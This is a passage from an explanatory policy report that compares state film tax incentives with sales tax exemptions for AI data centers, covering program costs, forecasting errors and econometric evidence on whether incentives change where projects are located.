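# What state film tax incentives teach about the competition for AI data centers and AI companies

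## State film incentives, data center tax breaks and the idea of a race to the bottom

Tax breaks are one of the main tools American states use to compete for business. To attract a factory, a head office or a film shoot, a state can offer to waive part of the company's tax bill or pay part of its costs. Economists have closely studied the incentives for film and television producers, because most states introduced one within two decades and many later withdrew it. Since the late 2000s, states have also offered incentives to the owners of data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, cloud services and now artificial intelligence. Such competition is a race to the bottom if each government cuts its taxes or loosens its rules further than it would if all of them could agree on a common level. With AI, the fear is that states may give away too much revenue to attract data centers,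 and may also hold back from regulating data centers and AI companies for fear of driving them away.

### The film programs

A film incentive pays back a share of what a production spends in the state on things like wages, sets, equipment and lodging. *Do Tax Incentives Affect Business Location and Economic Development?* (Button, 2019) compiled the history of every state's program from the statutes and put the typical rate since 2009 at 20 to 30 percent of qualifying spending. Some states pay in cash, but most give a tax credit. A visiting production company usually owes the state very little tax, so an ordinary credit is worth little to it. A refundable credit solves this because the state pays out in cash whatever exceeds the company's tax. A transferable credit solves it by letting the company sell the credit to another firm that does owe state tax, though the brokers who arrange these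 sales typically keep 20 to 30 percent. A company that spends $1 million under a 25 percent transferable credit therefore receives a $250,000 credit and ends up with perhaps $175,000 to $200,000, while the state gives up the full $250,000.

State film incentive programs hardly existed before the 1990s. Louisiana adopted the first in 1992, according to the Wyoming Legislature (2021). At the peak, in July 2009, 39 states and the District of Columbia had programs by Button's count. The Wyoming Legislature counted 44 states that year, probably because it included any form of incentive, whereas Button left out weak ones such as sales tax exemptions for filmmakers and credits that a company can neither cash in nor sell. By one estimate, the programs cost about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2010.

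Then states began to drop out, and by the end of 2017 fourteen had repealed or suspended a program, among them Michigan, Florida, Iowa, New Jersey and Wisconsin. Maryland's gap lasted less than two years, and several other states later brought their programs back. The number of states with a program, 32 in the Wyoming paper of 2021, has risen again. *How Film & TV Production Incentives Have Turned Into an Arms Race* (2026), from the entertainment data company Luminate, lists 38 states plus the District of Columbia. Wisconsin's program returned in January 2026. New Jersey's is back too, and producers like it because it sets no limit on what one project can claim. New York now budgets $800 million a year and California $750 million, so those two states alone have set aside as much as the whole country spent in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. In September, Bramwell (2026) reported in *Hollywood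 Would Get 20% Federal Film Tax Credit Under Proposed New Bill* that a bill in Congress would add a federal credit worth 20 percent of a production's US labor costs.

### The data center exemptions

Data centers come in two main commercial forms. Cloud and AI companies build hyperscale centers for their own use, while the owners of colocation centers lease space to tenants. The servers in both are expensive and wear out or become outdated within a few years. Without an exemption, buyers in most states would owe sales tax on them, at a combined state and local rate of around 6 percent or more. The standard data center subsidy exempts servers, cooling systems, backup generators and other power equipment from that tax, and usually their replacements. The state's forgone revenue is the tax it would have collected on those same purchases.

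Virginia popularized the sales tax exemption for data centers. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, Walczak's paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, describes how the early internet industry gathered around Ashburn, in the north of the state, because companies wanted to be near the fiber lines and each other. But by the late 2000s Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states that offered tax relief, and its lawmakers responded with a package that included the exemption. Other states saw the construction that followed and copied the package. Washington exempted data centers in its rural counties in 2010 and extended the break to three urban counties in 2022. Georgia passed its exemption in 2018.

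Data center tax breaks were small for years. The Associated Press found nearly $1.5 billion in tax incentives to hundreds of data center projects over a decade in its review of state records, according to GigaLaw's *Governments Offer $1.5B in Tax Incentives for Data Center Projects* (2015). States spent about that much on film in 2010 alone. By fiscal 2025, Texas alone expected to forgo $1 billion in a single year, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), a report from Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies.

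The number of states with data center incentives depends on what is counted and when, so a range such as the "around 38 to 40" that Robinson (2026) gave late in the year, in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*, is about as exact as a count can be. The National Conference of State Legislatures (2026), which serves lawmakers and their staff, counted 37 states with dedicated incentives in February 2026. Its count had risen to 38 by the end of April, when Plautz and Tomich (2026) quoted it in *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) counts 40 in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers*, where it also includes special utility rates and breaks on property or corporate income tax. Walczak also counts 38, but includes the five states that have no general sales tax to waive and leaves out Arizona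 and Ohio, which have stopped granting new exemptions. Without those five states, the count is 33. A year earlier, LeRoy and Tarczynska counted 32, looking only at state programs written for the industry. The list also changes as states act, and Maine and seven others cut back their breaks in 2026.

Analysts disagree about whether the exemption is a subsidy. Walczak argues that it is ordinary tax treatment, because a sales tax should fall on the final consumer, and taxing a company's machines as well builds the tax into prices at every stage of production. For this reason, 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt factory machinery without requiring promises about jobs or investment. Data centers get the same relief only if they meet conditions, which makes it look like a favor. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that the data center company is the end user of the servers, would normally owe the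 tax, and does not need the help. The disagreement matters a good deal for whether a state should count the exemption as lost revenue, because in Walczak's view the state never had a claim to the money. It matters much less for competition between states. If one state taxes servers and its neighbor does not, a company saves the same amount by building next door, whether or not the exemption is called a subsidy.

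### Subsidy races and regulatory races

Suppose a project is worth $100 million in wages and taxes to the state that gets it, and two states suit the company equally well. If neither offers a subsidy, the company picks one, and that state gains the full $100 million. But the other state could offer $30 million, win the project and still come out $70 million ahead. The first state then offers $40 million, and the bidding continues until the winner has given up most of what the project was worth. The company would have built in one of the two states anyway, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to offer nothing. Without such an agreement, a state that holds back risks losing the project to the other.

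This conclusion depends on the two states being equally good sites and valuing the project equally. If the project is worth $100 million to a poor county and $20 million to a rich one, bidding may send it where it does more good. Some people defend the contest for that reason. The company still gets most of what the losing bidder was willing to pay.

In a regulatory race, state legislatures compete by dropping or softening requirements on pollution, power supply or the safety testing of AI models, because they expect companies to go where those requirements are absent. The two races can happen together or separately.

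Several states, for instance, give tax breaks and demand stricter conduct in return. Illinois grants its exemption only to data centers that are carbon neutral or earn a green building certificate, and Michigan and Washington also tie theirs to clean energy. These states compete with money while their rules for the subsidized centers get tighter. (The condition can point the other way: West Virginia lawmakers have considered a tax break only for data centers that run on coal.)

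Plautz and Tomich describe a bill by Colorado state senator Cathy Kipp that would have made new data centers cover their hourly electricity use with renewable power. In the spring of 2026, critics said companies would go to Wyoming instead, which has no such requirement. Wyoming also exempts data centers from sales tax, so a company that went there might benefit from both policies, but the critics' argument would apply even if neither state offered tax breaks. A second Colorado bill would have given tax breaks to data centers that met environmental standards. Both bills had stalled by late April.

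### Measuring what a subsidy does

When construction follows a new state tax break, economists use three tools to check whether the tax break caused it. A single example can show how the tools fit together.

Suppose a state grows from ten data centers to twenty in the five years after it adopts an exemption, while similar states without one each grow from ten to seventeen. A difference-in-differences comparison subtracts the other states' increase of seven from this state's increase of ten and attributes the remaining three centers to the exemption, though officials may credit it with all ten. The but-for share, the fraction of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy, is then 30 percent. If the state waived $10 million of tax for each of the ten new centers, it gave up $100 million to get three, or about $33 million for each of the three.

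The subtraction assumes that, without the exemption, the state would have grown at the same pace as the comparison states, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years, and Button also adjusts for trends that were already different. The estimate is also too high when a subsidy draws projects away from the comparison states. If the exemption drew one project away from each, those states would otherwise have reached eighteen, and the true effect is two.

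The but-for share can change whether a program looks worthwhile. Georgia's official review, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), put it at 30 percent, while the 2022 review had used 90 percent. The difference may be due entirely to method. The 2022 reviewers assumed their figure, taking it from a Virginia study, whereas the 2025 figure comes from a statistical model of data centers across all 50 states. On the numbers above, a 90 percent share would mean the tax break brought in nine centers at about $11 million each.

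Economists use an input-output model to estimate how much activity follows from a given amount of spending. They add up a project's direct spending, its suppliers' spending, and what all the workers spend from their wages, using fixed ratios for each industry. If the ten new centers spend $100 million each and every dollar leads to $1.50 of total activity, the model yields $1.5 billion. Only three came because of the exemption, however, so the state should credit it with $450 million. Justice and Shepherd make this reduction, but a study that skips it counts every project as a gain. Because its ratios are fixed, the model also treats workers as if they had been idle, even when a builder hires electricians away from other jobs.

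The fiscal return measures only the tax revenue that the state recovers for each dollar of subsidy. If each of the three additional centers pays $5 million in taxes, the state recovers $15 million of its $100 million, or 15 cents on the dollar. This excludes taxes from the other seven centers, which the state would have collected without the subsidy.

### How far film can stand in for data centers

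Button treats film as a "most likely" case, where incentives ought to work if they work anywhere. Productions can shoot most scenes almost anywhere, bring their leading actors, directors and managers with them, build little that lasts, and increasingly choose locations based on cost. The subsidies are also very large relative to production costs. If such offers fail to move film production, smaller offers should do even less for businesses tied to a place. He found more television series in states that adopted incentives but no meaningful effect on feature films or film employment.

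The inference to data centers is sound only if they are harder to move than film productions, and people in the field disagree about that. Justice and Shepherd describe the tax break as far from the main factor in choosing a site. Companies first rule out places prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes, then look for roads, water, power and fiber lines. Walczak says that many sites pass those tests and that the sales tax may decide among them. Button thinks his findings apply best to industries in which cost outweighs other considerations, which may include data centers when the owner has several workable sites. The size of the offer does support Button's reasoning. A film incentive covers a fifth or more of spending, while the sales tax on a $1 billion data center comes to about $58 million in the first year, or just under 6 percent, in an estimate that Walczak cites. The exemption keeps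 saving operators of the most advanced centers money after that, because they replace their servers within about three years.

Both industries cluster, film in Los Angeles and New York and data centers in northern Virginia, and both kinds of incentive program spread as states copied their rivals. But a state that ends its film program can lose the next season's shoots at once, because crews leave when a shoot is over. Data center buildings stay for decades, so a state that ends its exemption keeps the ones it has, although their owners may be slower to put new servers in them.

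Data centers also make demands on their hosts that film crews do not. Georgia's largest utility has said it may need up to 10,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, about 80 percent of it for expected data centers. The host therefore has more to regulate and more to lose by regulating badly. But data centers offer less in jobs. Film incentives pay for a large amount of wages, even if the work is temporary. A data center needs many builders for two or three years, then almost always fewer than 100 permanent staff, and more often fewer than 50. In Georgia's larger counties, a center qualifies for the tax break with $250 million of investment and 25 jobs, or $10 million per job.

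Demand for data centers is also more concentrated than demand for film locations. Button's main database lists more than 61,000 feature films by a great many producers. A handful of companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Meta and Alphabet, dominate the demand for data centers, and each can get several states to compete for a single site. Having so few companies also makes the evidence thinner. In 2022 so few had claimed Georgia's exemption that confidentiality rules kept the tax data out of the state's review, and the 2025 review included only 34 centers in Georgia that had used the exemption or applied for it.

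The evidence from film is therefore more useful for some of the three questions about competition for AI than for others. It is most useful on whether subsidies pay off, measured by the projects that would not otherwise have come and the revenue that states recover. It offers very little on whether states loosen their rules to compete, because they competed for film shoots mostly with money. Evidence on that question has to come from data center permits and state AI bills. The third question is what can restrain the competition. Many states chose on their own to stop competing for film, and some later resumed. The alternatives are an interstate compact, which is a binding agreement that several states enact in the same words, and preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's.

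## How the tax breaks are built and why their cost grows

Data center exemptions have caused bigger surprises in state budgets than film credits, even though an exemption can never be worth more than the sales tax on the equipment and a film credit can be worth far more than the production company's whole tax bill. This is because the exemptions cover replacement servers for years after a building opens, and almost no state limits their total cost.

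### A film credit, dollar by dollar

Suppose a company spends $10 million making a film, $8 million of it on things the host state counts, such as local crew, hotels and set construction. The other $2 million, for editing done elsewhere, doesn't qualify. At 25 percent, the middle of the usual range, the credit on the $8 million is $2 million. The company exists only to make this film and owes the state perhaps $50,000 in tax.

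If the $2 million credit is refundable, the first $50,000 cancels the company's tax bill and the state pays it the remaining $1.95 million in cash. If the credit is transferable, the company uses $50,000 itself and has to find a buyer for the rest, which brings in about $1.46 million at 75 cents on the dollar. The other $490,000 or so goes to the broker and to the buyer, perhaps an insurer, which uses the credit to settle $1.95 million of its own state taxes for less than that. The state gives up $2 million in both cases, but with the transferable credit only about 76 cents of each dollar reaches the film.

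Either way, the state pays once. Producers who return to film a sequel have to apply for a new credit, and by then the legislature may have changed the rate or ended the program.

### A data center exemption, year by year

*State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak 2025), written for the Tax Foundation, a tax policy research group, estimates first-year sales tax on a $1 billion data center at about $58 million. It assumes $225 million in spending on the building, $775 million on equipment, and the national average combined state and local sales tax rate of 7.52 percent.

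The cost in later years depends on how long each piece of equipment lasts. Walczak's assumptions give the following averages:

| Equipment | First purchase | Years of use | Average replacement per year | Tax waived per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips | $581.3 million | 5 | $116.3 million | $8.74 million |
| Batteries | $62.0 million | 10 | $6.2 million | $0.47 million |
| Chillers | $62.0 million | 20 | $3.1 million | $0.23 million |
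| Switchgear | $38.8 million | 25 | $1.6 million | $0.12 million |
| Diesel generators | $23.3 million | 25 | $0.9 million | $0.07 million |
| Racks and other items | $7.8 million | 25 | $0.3 million | $0.02 million |

The last column adds up to the $9.7 million a year in Walczak's paper, and servers account for nine tenths of it. After about six years, the tax waived on replacements equals the tax waived when the center opened. Over ten years, the state waives a total of about $145 million.

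If companies replace servers every three years, the cycle Walczak gives for AI centers, the yearly figure would rise to about $15.5 million and the ten-year total to nearly $200 million. Three years may not become the normal cycle. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) keeps five years as the rule of thumb and says more companies are moving to longer cycles. The model also assumes that companies replace equipment at its original price, so a company that replaces old chips with more expensive ones would save more than the model shows.

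Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau expects the state to forgo $1.5 billion during construction and $269 million in each later year if companies build four planned projects there, according to the trade site AutoInformed. The yearly loss would be 18 percent of the loss during construction, close to the 17 percent in Walczak's model.

The operator keeps the whole saving, since there is no credit to sell and no broker to pay. But the state also gives up local governments' revenue, usually without giving them a say. When a state certifies a data center as exempt, LeRoy and Tarczynska explain, the certificate typically covers the local share of the tax too. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408* (2026) puts the average local sales tax there at 3.49 percent, on top of the state's 4 percent. At those rates, exempting Walczak's $775 million of equipment would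 cost the state $31 million and local governments $27 million.

### Why the cost has no ceiling

Many states cap what they spend on film credits. New York and California set aside a fixed sum each year, and when it runs out, the remaining productions wait or go elsewhere. A state with a $100 million cap and a 25 percent credit can support $400 million of filming. If producers want to shoot $800 million worth, half of it gets no credit and the state still pays $100 million. Without a cap, the state would owe $200 million. Georgia has long run its film credit without a cap, so its cost depends on how much producers decide to spend.

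Nearly all data center exemptions are uncapped, like Georgia's film credit. As of April 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that limited how much tax one facility or company could avoid, or how much revenue the state could forgo in a year. New Jersey, which offered a tax credit instead of an exemption, capped it at $500 million, so lawmakers knew the most it could cost. The state awarded half of that to a single project, and lawmakers moved in August to eliminate the rest, according to The Daily Signal's *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*.

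Legislators wrote most of the qualifying conditions when data centers were much smaller, so the conditions do little to limit the cost. Virginia normally requires $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs. In fiscal 2025, the average company claiming its exemption bought about $590 million of exempt equipment. In 2024, Georgia added a charge for large buyers, who pay a tenth of the state rate on their first $15 million of computer equipment each year, or $60,000.

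The exemptions also last a long time. In Texas, a center that commits $200 million gets ten years free of state sales tax, or fifteen if its investment passes $250 million within five years. Projects of at least $500 million can get twenty years, and the local tax is waived as well. Walczak notes that an operator on the ten-year term knows it will eventually pay tax on new servers. This is a drawback for the company, but the end of the exemption is one of the few points at which a center's cost to the state can fall.

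### Forecasts in Virginia, Texas and Ohio

Companies claiming Virginia's exemption reported $1.29 billion of waived tax in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation, which did not check the figures independently. The number of claimants rose only from 48 to 56. Most of the growth came from larger purchases per company. The average claimant bought about $450 million of exempt equipment in fiscal 2024 and about $590 million in fiscal 2025.

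Earlier figures for Virginia were much too low. A state evaluation put the cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, but the next year's evaluation used a new method and put it at $411 million. Missing data may explain part of the difference. Until 2022, the state collected data only from companies still in their initial performance period, so it did not know what older centers were spending on replacements.

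Figures for a single year can look contradictory. For fiscal 2024, Virginia's audited accounts show $732 million in revenue forgone, while the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, put it at $1 billion, according to Virginia Business. The companies' total was $1.29 billion, which includes local and regional tax, while the two lower figures appear to cover only the state's share. That share was about 74 percent in fiscal 2023. At the same split, the state would have forgone about $1.4 billion of the $1.94 billion in 2025. JLARC's total for the five years to June 2025 is more than $4.05 billion, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. That total does not subtract the revenue the centers bring in, which the commission puts at 22 cents of state revenue per dollar forgone, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026).

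Texas underestimated the cost of its data center tax exemption by more. The exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 and more than $150 million in 2023, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). In February 2023 the state comptroller's office forecast a cost of about $130 million for fiscal 2025. Its next report, in January 2025, raised that to $1 billion. The estimate for 2026 is at least $1.3 billion. For the two-year budget covering 2027 and 2028, the office once expected about $180 million and now expects $3.2 billion, roughly 18 times as much.

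So the 2023 forecast for fiscal 2025 was lower than what the exemption actually cost in 2023. The same thing happened in Ohio. LeRoy and Tarczynska's April 2025 list has Ohio losing $127 million that year, but later figures relayed by AutoInformed show losses of $555 million for 2024 and $1.6 billion for 2025. Forecasters in both states started from outdated figures for what the exemptions already cost, so a better prediction of the AI boom would have fixed only part of the error.

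Having so few buyers also makes the forecasts harder. In Indiana, more than 83 percent of the exemption's value in 2025 went to Amazon, so the state's forecast was mostly a forecast of one company's purchases. A film office has an easier job because it deals with dozens of productions, and cancellations of some can offset overruns on others.

### Reconciling Georgia's figures

Published costs for Georgia's exemption range from a few hundred million dollars to $2.5 billion, and much of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Georgia has two exemptions that data centers can use. The older one, from 2001, covers companies in certain industries that buy at least $15 million of computer equipment in a year, according to an evaluation on the state's Open Georgia site. The newer one, from 2018, is for data centers.

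Justice and Shepherd's estimate covers only the newer exemption and only state tax. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026) used the state's tax expenditure reports, which cover both exemptions and include local tax.

| Amount | Period | Taxes | Exemptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $474 million | 2025 | State | Newer only | Justice and Shepherd |
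| More than $1 billion | Fiscal 2025 | State and local | Both | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| $327 million | Fiscal 2026, forecast in May 2025 | State and local | Both | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, forecast in January 2026 | State and local | Both | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

For 2025, the gap is fairly easy to close. Adding local tax at 3.49 percent takes the $474 million to about $890 million, and the older exemption could plausibly supply the rest of the "more than $1 billion". (There is a small complication with dates, because the state auditor's summary assigns the $474 million to fiscal 2025 and the fiscal note assigns it to the calendar year.)

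For 2026, the same step raises Justice and Shepherd's estimate from $625 million to about $1.17 billion, less than half of $2.5 billion. The remaining $1.3 billion must come from the older exemption, a higher forecast of purchases, or both.

The jump from $327 million to $2.5 billion, however, was a forecasting error. The state published the two forecasts only eight months apart, and both cover the same taxes, exemptions and year. The first forecast was even below Justice and Shepherd's $474 million, although it was for a later year and counted more.

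Because the two exemptions overlap, Georgia cannot recover most of its forgone revenue by repealing only one of them. Senate Bill 408, proposed in 2026, would have ended the newer exemption in January 2027. In its note on the bill, the Georgia Office of Planning and Budget put data center equipment purchases that year at $19 billion, on which the state's tax would be $762 million. But 82.4 percent of those purchases would also qualify under the older exemption, so the state could tax only $3.4 billion of them, for about $134 million. The projected gain becomes large only after the older exemption expires at the end of 2028, reaching $859 million in fiscal 2030, or $601 million if 30 percent of the activity disappeared along with the exemption.

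### Meta's package in Louisiana

A single company's deal for a very large project can rival a whole state's program. Meta is building Hyperion, a data center that the state announced as a $10 billion investment, in Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana. The tax break exempts Meta from state and local sales tax on the center's equipment for 20 years. The legislature passed a bill allowing it, and parish commissioners reportedly approved it in July 2024. The formal recipient is Laidley LLC, a Delaware company affiliated with Meta.

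Louisiana's sales tax break for Meta's data center is worth about $3.3 billion, the news site Sherwood News estimates in *Meta's $10 billion Louisiana data center is getting $3.3 billion* (Angelo, 2026). It multiplied Louisiana's combined sales tax rate of 9.56 percent by roughly $35 billion of chips. The state's revenue department did not respond to Angelo's questions. The chips alone would cost more than three times the announced $10 billion investment, so that figure presumably excludes most of them.

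The real figure could be much higher or much lower. If the $35 billion buys one generation of chips, replacing them all once at the same price would double the estimate, and a center that replaces its chips every three years would do so six times within the 20 years. But if Meta would have built in another state without the exemption, Louisiana has lost no tax revenue by granting it. In return for the exemption, Meta has promised more than $300 million for roads, wastewater and other local infrastructure, and expects to support more than 500 permanent jobs.

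Amazon may have done even better in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Good Jobs First estimates its tax breaks at $8.2 billion over several decades.

### Whether the exemption is a subsidy

Walczak objects to calling any of these sums a cost. When Ohio lawmakers complained that their exemption had reached about $1.6 billion, Walczak replied that the faster-than-expected growth of data centers had not cost the state any revenue. Ohio's general fund was growing, from $34 billion in fiscal 2021 to an estimated $47 billion in fiscal 2027.

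Walczak uses groceries to show how a tax on servers would add to prices at each stage of production. A grocery chain relies on data centers to run its checkouts, prices, deliveries and payroll, and so do the farms and factories that supply it. Most states have chosen not to tax groceries, and a server tax would partly undo that choice without shoppers noticing.

Critics answer that much of what data centers produce also escapes sales tax. A web search is free, for instance, so taxing the servers may be the state's only chance to tax it. Walczak estimates that free services make up only about 15 percent of data services' output, and argues that a server tax would also fall on the other 85 percent.

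Both sides cite the conditions attached to the exemption. Only New York and West Virginia exempt all data centers without conditions, and Walczak takes the conditions elsewhere as a sign that data centers get slightly worse treatment than factories. Texas's unconditional exemption for manufacturers is worth $11.5 billion a year, nearly nine times as much as its exemption for data centers, and he knows of no political opposition to it. LeRoy and Tarczynska draw the opposite conclusion from the conditions. They argue that a state that gives up revenue in exchange for a company's promise to invest or hire is granting a tax abatement under the accounting standards for governments, and should report it as one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities also calls the exemptions subsidies.

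Part of the dispute is factual. Both sides can agree on how much equipment companies bought and what tax rate would have applied, and they could in principle settle how many of the centers would have come anyway. A state loses no sales tax on a center that came only because of the exemption, because otherwise there would have been no purchases to tax. The Virginia Department of Taxation acknowledges this and uses a but-for share (the share that would not have come without the exemption) of 90 percent. On that assumption, only about $194 million of the $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025 was lost. With the 30 percent that Justice and Shepherd found in Georgia, the loss would be about $1.36 billion.

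The rest of the dispute is about the baseline, the tax treatment each side considers normal. If businesses normally pay sales tax on their equipment, the exemption is a favor worth the amount of tax waived. If no business should pay sales tax on its machinery, the exemption is worth nothing, and California departs from the norm by charging Walczak's model center $72.7 million in its first year. Data on purchases can't settle which baseline is right.

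Existing law gives some guidance but does not fully support either side. The treatment of factories favors Walczak. But some states exempt only manufacturers' machinery by right, so a retailer or insurer there may pay tax on servers that a cloud company gets tax-free. Georgia's older exemption starts at $15 million, so a company buying $14 million of computers does not qualify, which is hard to call neutral. Walczak would presumably exempt the smaller buyer too, since the 2025 paper applies the same principle to retailers and insurance agencies. This would be consistent, but it would also cost states much more revenue, measured against the other side's baseline.

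This defense does not apply to film credits. In the example above, the production owed the state $50,000 and received a $2 million credit, most of it for wages and hotel bills. Only $50,000 of the credit reduced the company's own tax. The state either paid the rest in cash or let another company use it to reduce its tax. Walczak makes the same distinction, and says that refundable credits can "dip into the budget for additional spending". A state that only waives sales tax on a film crew's cameras and lumber could use the same argument as for servers, but the main film programs do not work that way. New Jersey's $500 million for data centers, which came as tax credits, is a subsidy on either baseline.

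## Whether tax breaks change where films are shot and data centers are built

Film is a better test of whether tax breaks bring in projects that would not have come otherwise than data centers are. Databases list where crews shot tens of thousands of films and series, while most of the evidence on what influences where data centers are built is indirect.

### Button's film data

Button counted a state as having an incentive only while it was accepting applications, and matched those dates to two databases of filming locations. The Internet Movie Database (IMDb), whose content comes from users, lists about 16,000 television series and 60,000 feature films with an American location. Studio System, a professionally maintained trade database, is more reliable but lists only 1,563 series and 8,968 films, all with national distribution.

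The IMDb records are rough in places. They don't give the year of filming, so Button assumed it was the year before release. He spread each series evenly over the years it was on air. He also divided each title equally among its listed locations, so a few days in Nevada could count as much as three months in Louisiana.

His regression is a difference-in-differences comparison across all the states at once:

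*filming in a state and year = effect of the incentive + the state's usual level + the national change that year + controls such as unemployment*

Because Button's equation includes each state's usual level of filming, it compares Louisiana with its own past, not with Wyoming. The national term removes changes that affect every state, such as the general growth in television production. The equation measures filming on a nearly logarithmic scale, so the estimates convert to percentages. For IMDb series, the estimated effect is 0.292, which means states shot 33.9 percent more series after adopting an incentive (e^0.292 = 1.339).

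### Why earlier trends matter

The 33.9 percent figure is probably wrong, and the same problem applies to claims about data centers. Suppose a state hosts 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 series in the five years before its credit and 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 in the five years after, while states without a credit stay at 8 throughout. The state's average rises from 8 to 13, so in a simple comparison the credit would appear to have added five series a year. But the state was already adding one series a year before the credit, and that growth rate did not change afterward.

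Button found this pattern in the IMDb data, where series filming was already rising faster in the states that later adopted incentives. To correct for it, he fitted a line to each state's years before adoption, extended the line forward, and counted only the filming above it. The estimated effect fell from 33.9 percent to 6.4 percent, which was no longer statistically significant. The Studio System data had no such earlier trend, and the effect there remained after the correction. The table gives his main estimates with and without the correction.

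| Outcome | Data | Without trend control | With trend control | Distinguishable from chance with the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television series | IMDb | +33.9% | +6.4% | No |
| Television series | Studio System | +55.4% | +37.7% | Yes |
| Feature films | IMDb | −3% | −3% | No |
| Feature films | Studio System | +7.9% | +5.4% | Borderline |
| Film jobs | Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | No effect | +8.4% | Yes |
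| Film jobs | County Business Patterns | −3% | −4% | No |
| Film businesses | Quarterly Census | −3% | +5% | No |
| Average weekly film wage | Quarterly Census | −5% | +3% | No |

The percentage gains for television sound large because most states started with few series. The average state had 2.7 Studio System series a year before it adopted an incentive, so a 55.4 percent increase is only 1.5 more series a year. With the trend control, the gain is about one series a year. The 6.4 percent gain in the IMDb data is 0.67 of a series. The number of feature films barely changed in either database. On the most generous reading of the Studio System figures, a state gained about one film every two and a half years.

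The trend control assumes that a state on the rise would have kept rising without the credit, but some of those states might have stalled. That is a reason to read Button's television results as a range and to give more weight to the Studio System end, where the data are better and the result doesn't depend on the control.

### Jobs, neighbors and repeals

A state that pays a quarter of a production's costs usually hopes to build a lasting film industry. Button checked for one using two government counts of employment. In one, employment rose 8.4 percent after he controlled for trends. That is 146 jobs in the average adopting state, or 314 at the top of the margin of error. But the rise appeared only six to nine years after adoption and then faded, and the other count showed no rise. He also found no convincing effect on wages or the number of film businesses.

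These counts leave out freelancers, but Button argues that most film crew members are legally employees because the producer controls their hours and work. In Louisiana and New Mexico, two states with supposedly successful programs, film production had between 3.8 and 6.7 employees for every contractor. He also checked independent artists and payroll companies, where some of the uncounted workers might appear, along with caterers, hotels, costume rental, truck rental and commercial landlords. He looked at three outcomes in each of these seven industries, and a few of the 21 estimates were positive, about as many as chance would produce.

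Productions that moved from one state to another could inflate all these results, so Button accounted for how many nearby states had incentives, compared states only with others in their region, and excluded California and New York, which had the most filming to lose. His conclusions held each time. Incentives in nearby states were even associated with slightly more television filming, perhaps because some of the work spills over a border, although most of those estimates were too imprecise to rely on. These checks detect moves between neighboring states better than moves across the country, which producers can make just as easily.

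The television gains went mostly to states that already had a medium or large film industry, about the size of Oklahoma's or bigger. In the Studio System data, they also went mostly to states that adopted incentives early, when few others had them. Raising the incentive rate made no consistent difference. When states repealed their incentives, the Studio System gain disappeared, while the IMDb count seemed to stay higher. Button calls the repeal analysis preliminary because the first repeal came only in 2009.

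To explain why series respond to tax breaks when films don't, Button suggests that learning a new state's rules, locations and crews takes about as much effort for a three-month film shoot as for several seasons of television, so it is more often worthwhile for a series.

### Which producers respond

Owens and Rennhoff (2020), in *Motion picture production incentives and filming location decisions*, found a larger effect on feature films than Button did. They studied 16,725 movies from 1999 to 2013 and modeled each as a choice among places where the producers could plausibly have shot it, using a machine-learning method to narrow the list. They then estimated the weights on scenery, cost, incentives and other factors that make the producers' actual choices most likely. If producers often chose a state with a refundable credit over an otherwise similar state without one, the credit gets a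 large weight.

Mid-sized studios responded to every kind of incentive. Major studios responded only to refundable and transferable credits. They responded more to refundable ones, which is consistent with studios losing part of a transferable credit's value when they sell it. Independent producers did not respond to any incentive. Many states require a minimum spend, and small films may fall below it.

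This partly explains the disagreement. Button's IMDb count gives a studio picture and a tiny independent film the same weight, and independents probably make up most of the 60,000 films, so the count could miss a real effect on a few hundred larger movies. The Studio System data, which leave out most small films, do show a slight rise. The two methods also treat states that were already becoming popular differently. Button's trend control subtracts that growth, whereas a model of individual choices can attribute some of it to an incentive introduced at the same time.

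Owens and Rennhoff also found no strong evidence that incentives create a permanent movie industry. The effect in the largest states is still disputed. Button describes a 2017 study by Swenson that concluded incentives had raised film employment in New York and California, and a more detailed one by Thom that found no effect in California. He gives studies of those two states little weight because no other state makes a fair comparison.

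Film incentives can move some productions, mainly series and studio movies, without moving the industry itself. States paid for a larger effect, but this result does not support the claim that companies ignore incentives.

### How companies choose a data center site

Data centers need far more electricity than film crews, and *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, a 2026 study by Ma, ranks power first among the things companies look for in a site. The largest centers need hundreds of megawatts and a quick connection to the grid. Fiber lines rank close behind, followed by a cool climate, which lowers cooling costs, and by natural hazards and water supply, which Georgia's reviewers also mention. Tax incentives rank lower, alongside permitting and land prices. The ranking summarizes earlier work and is not an estimate, and elsewhere Ma lists favorable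 state taxes among the reasons data centers cluster where they do.

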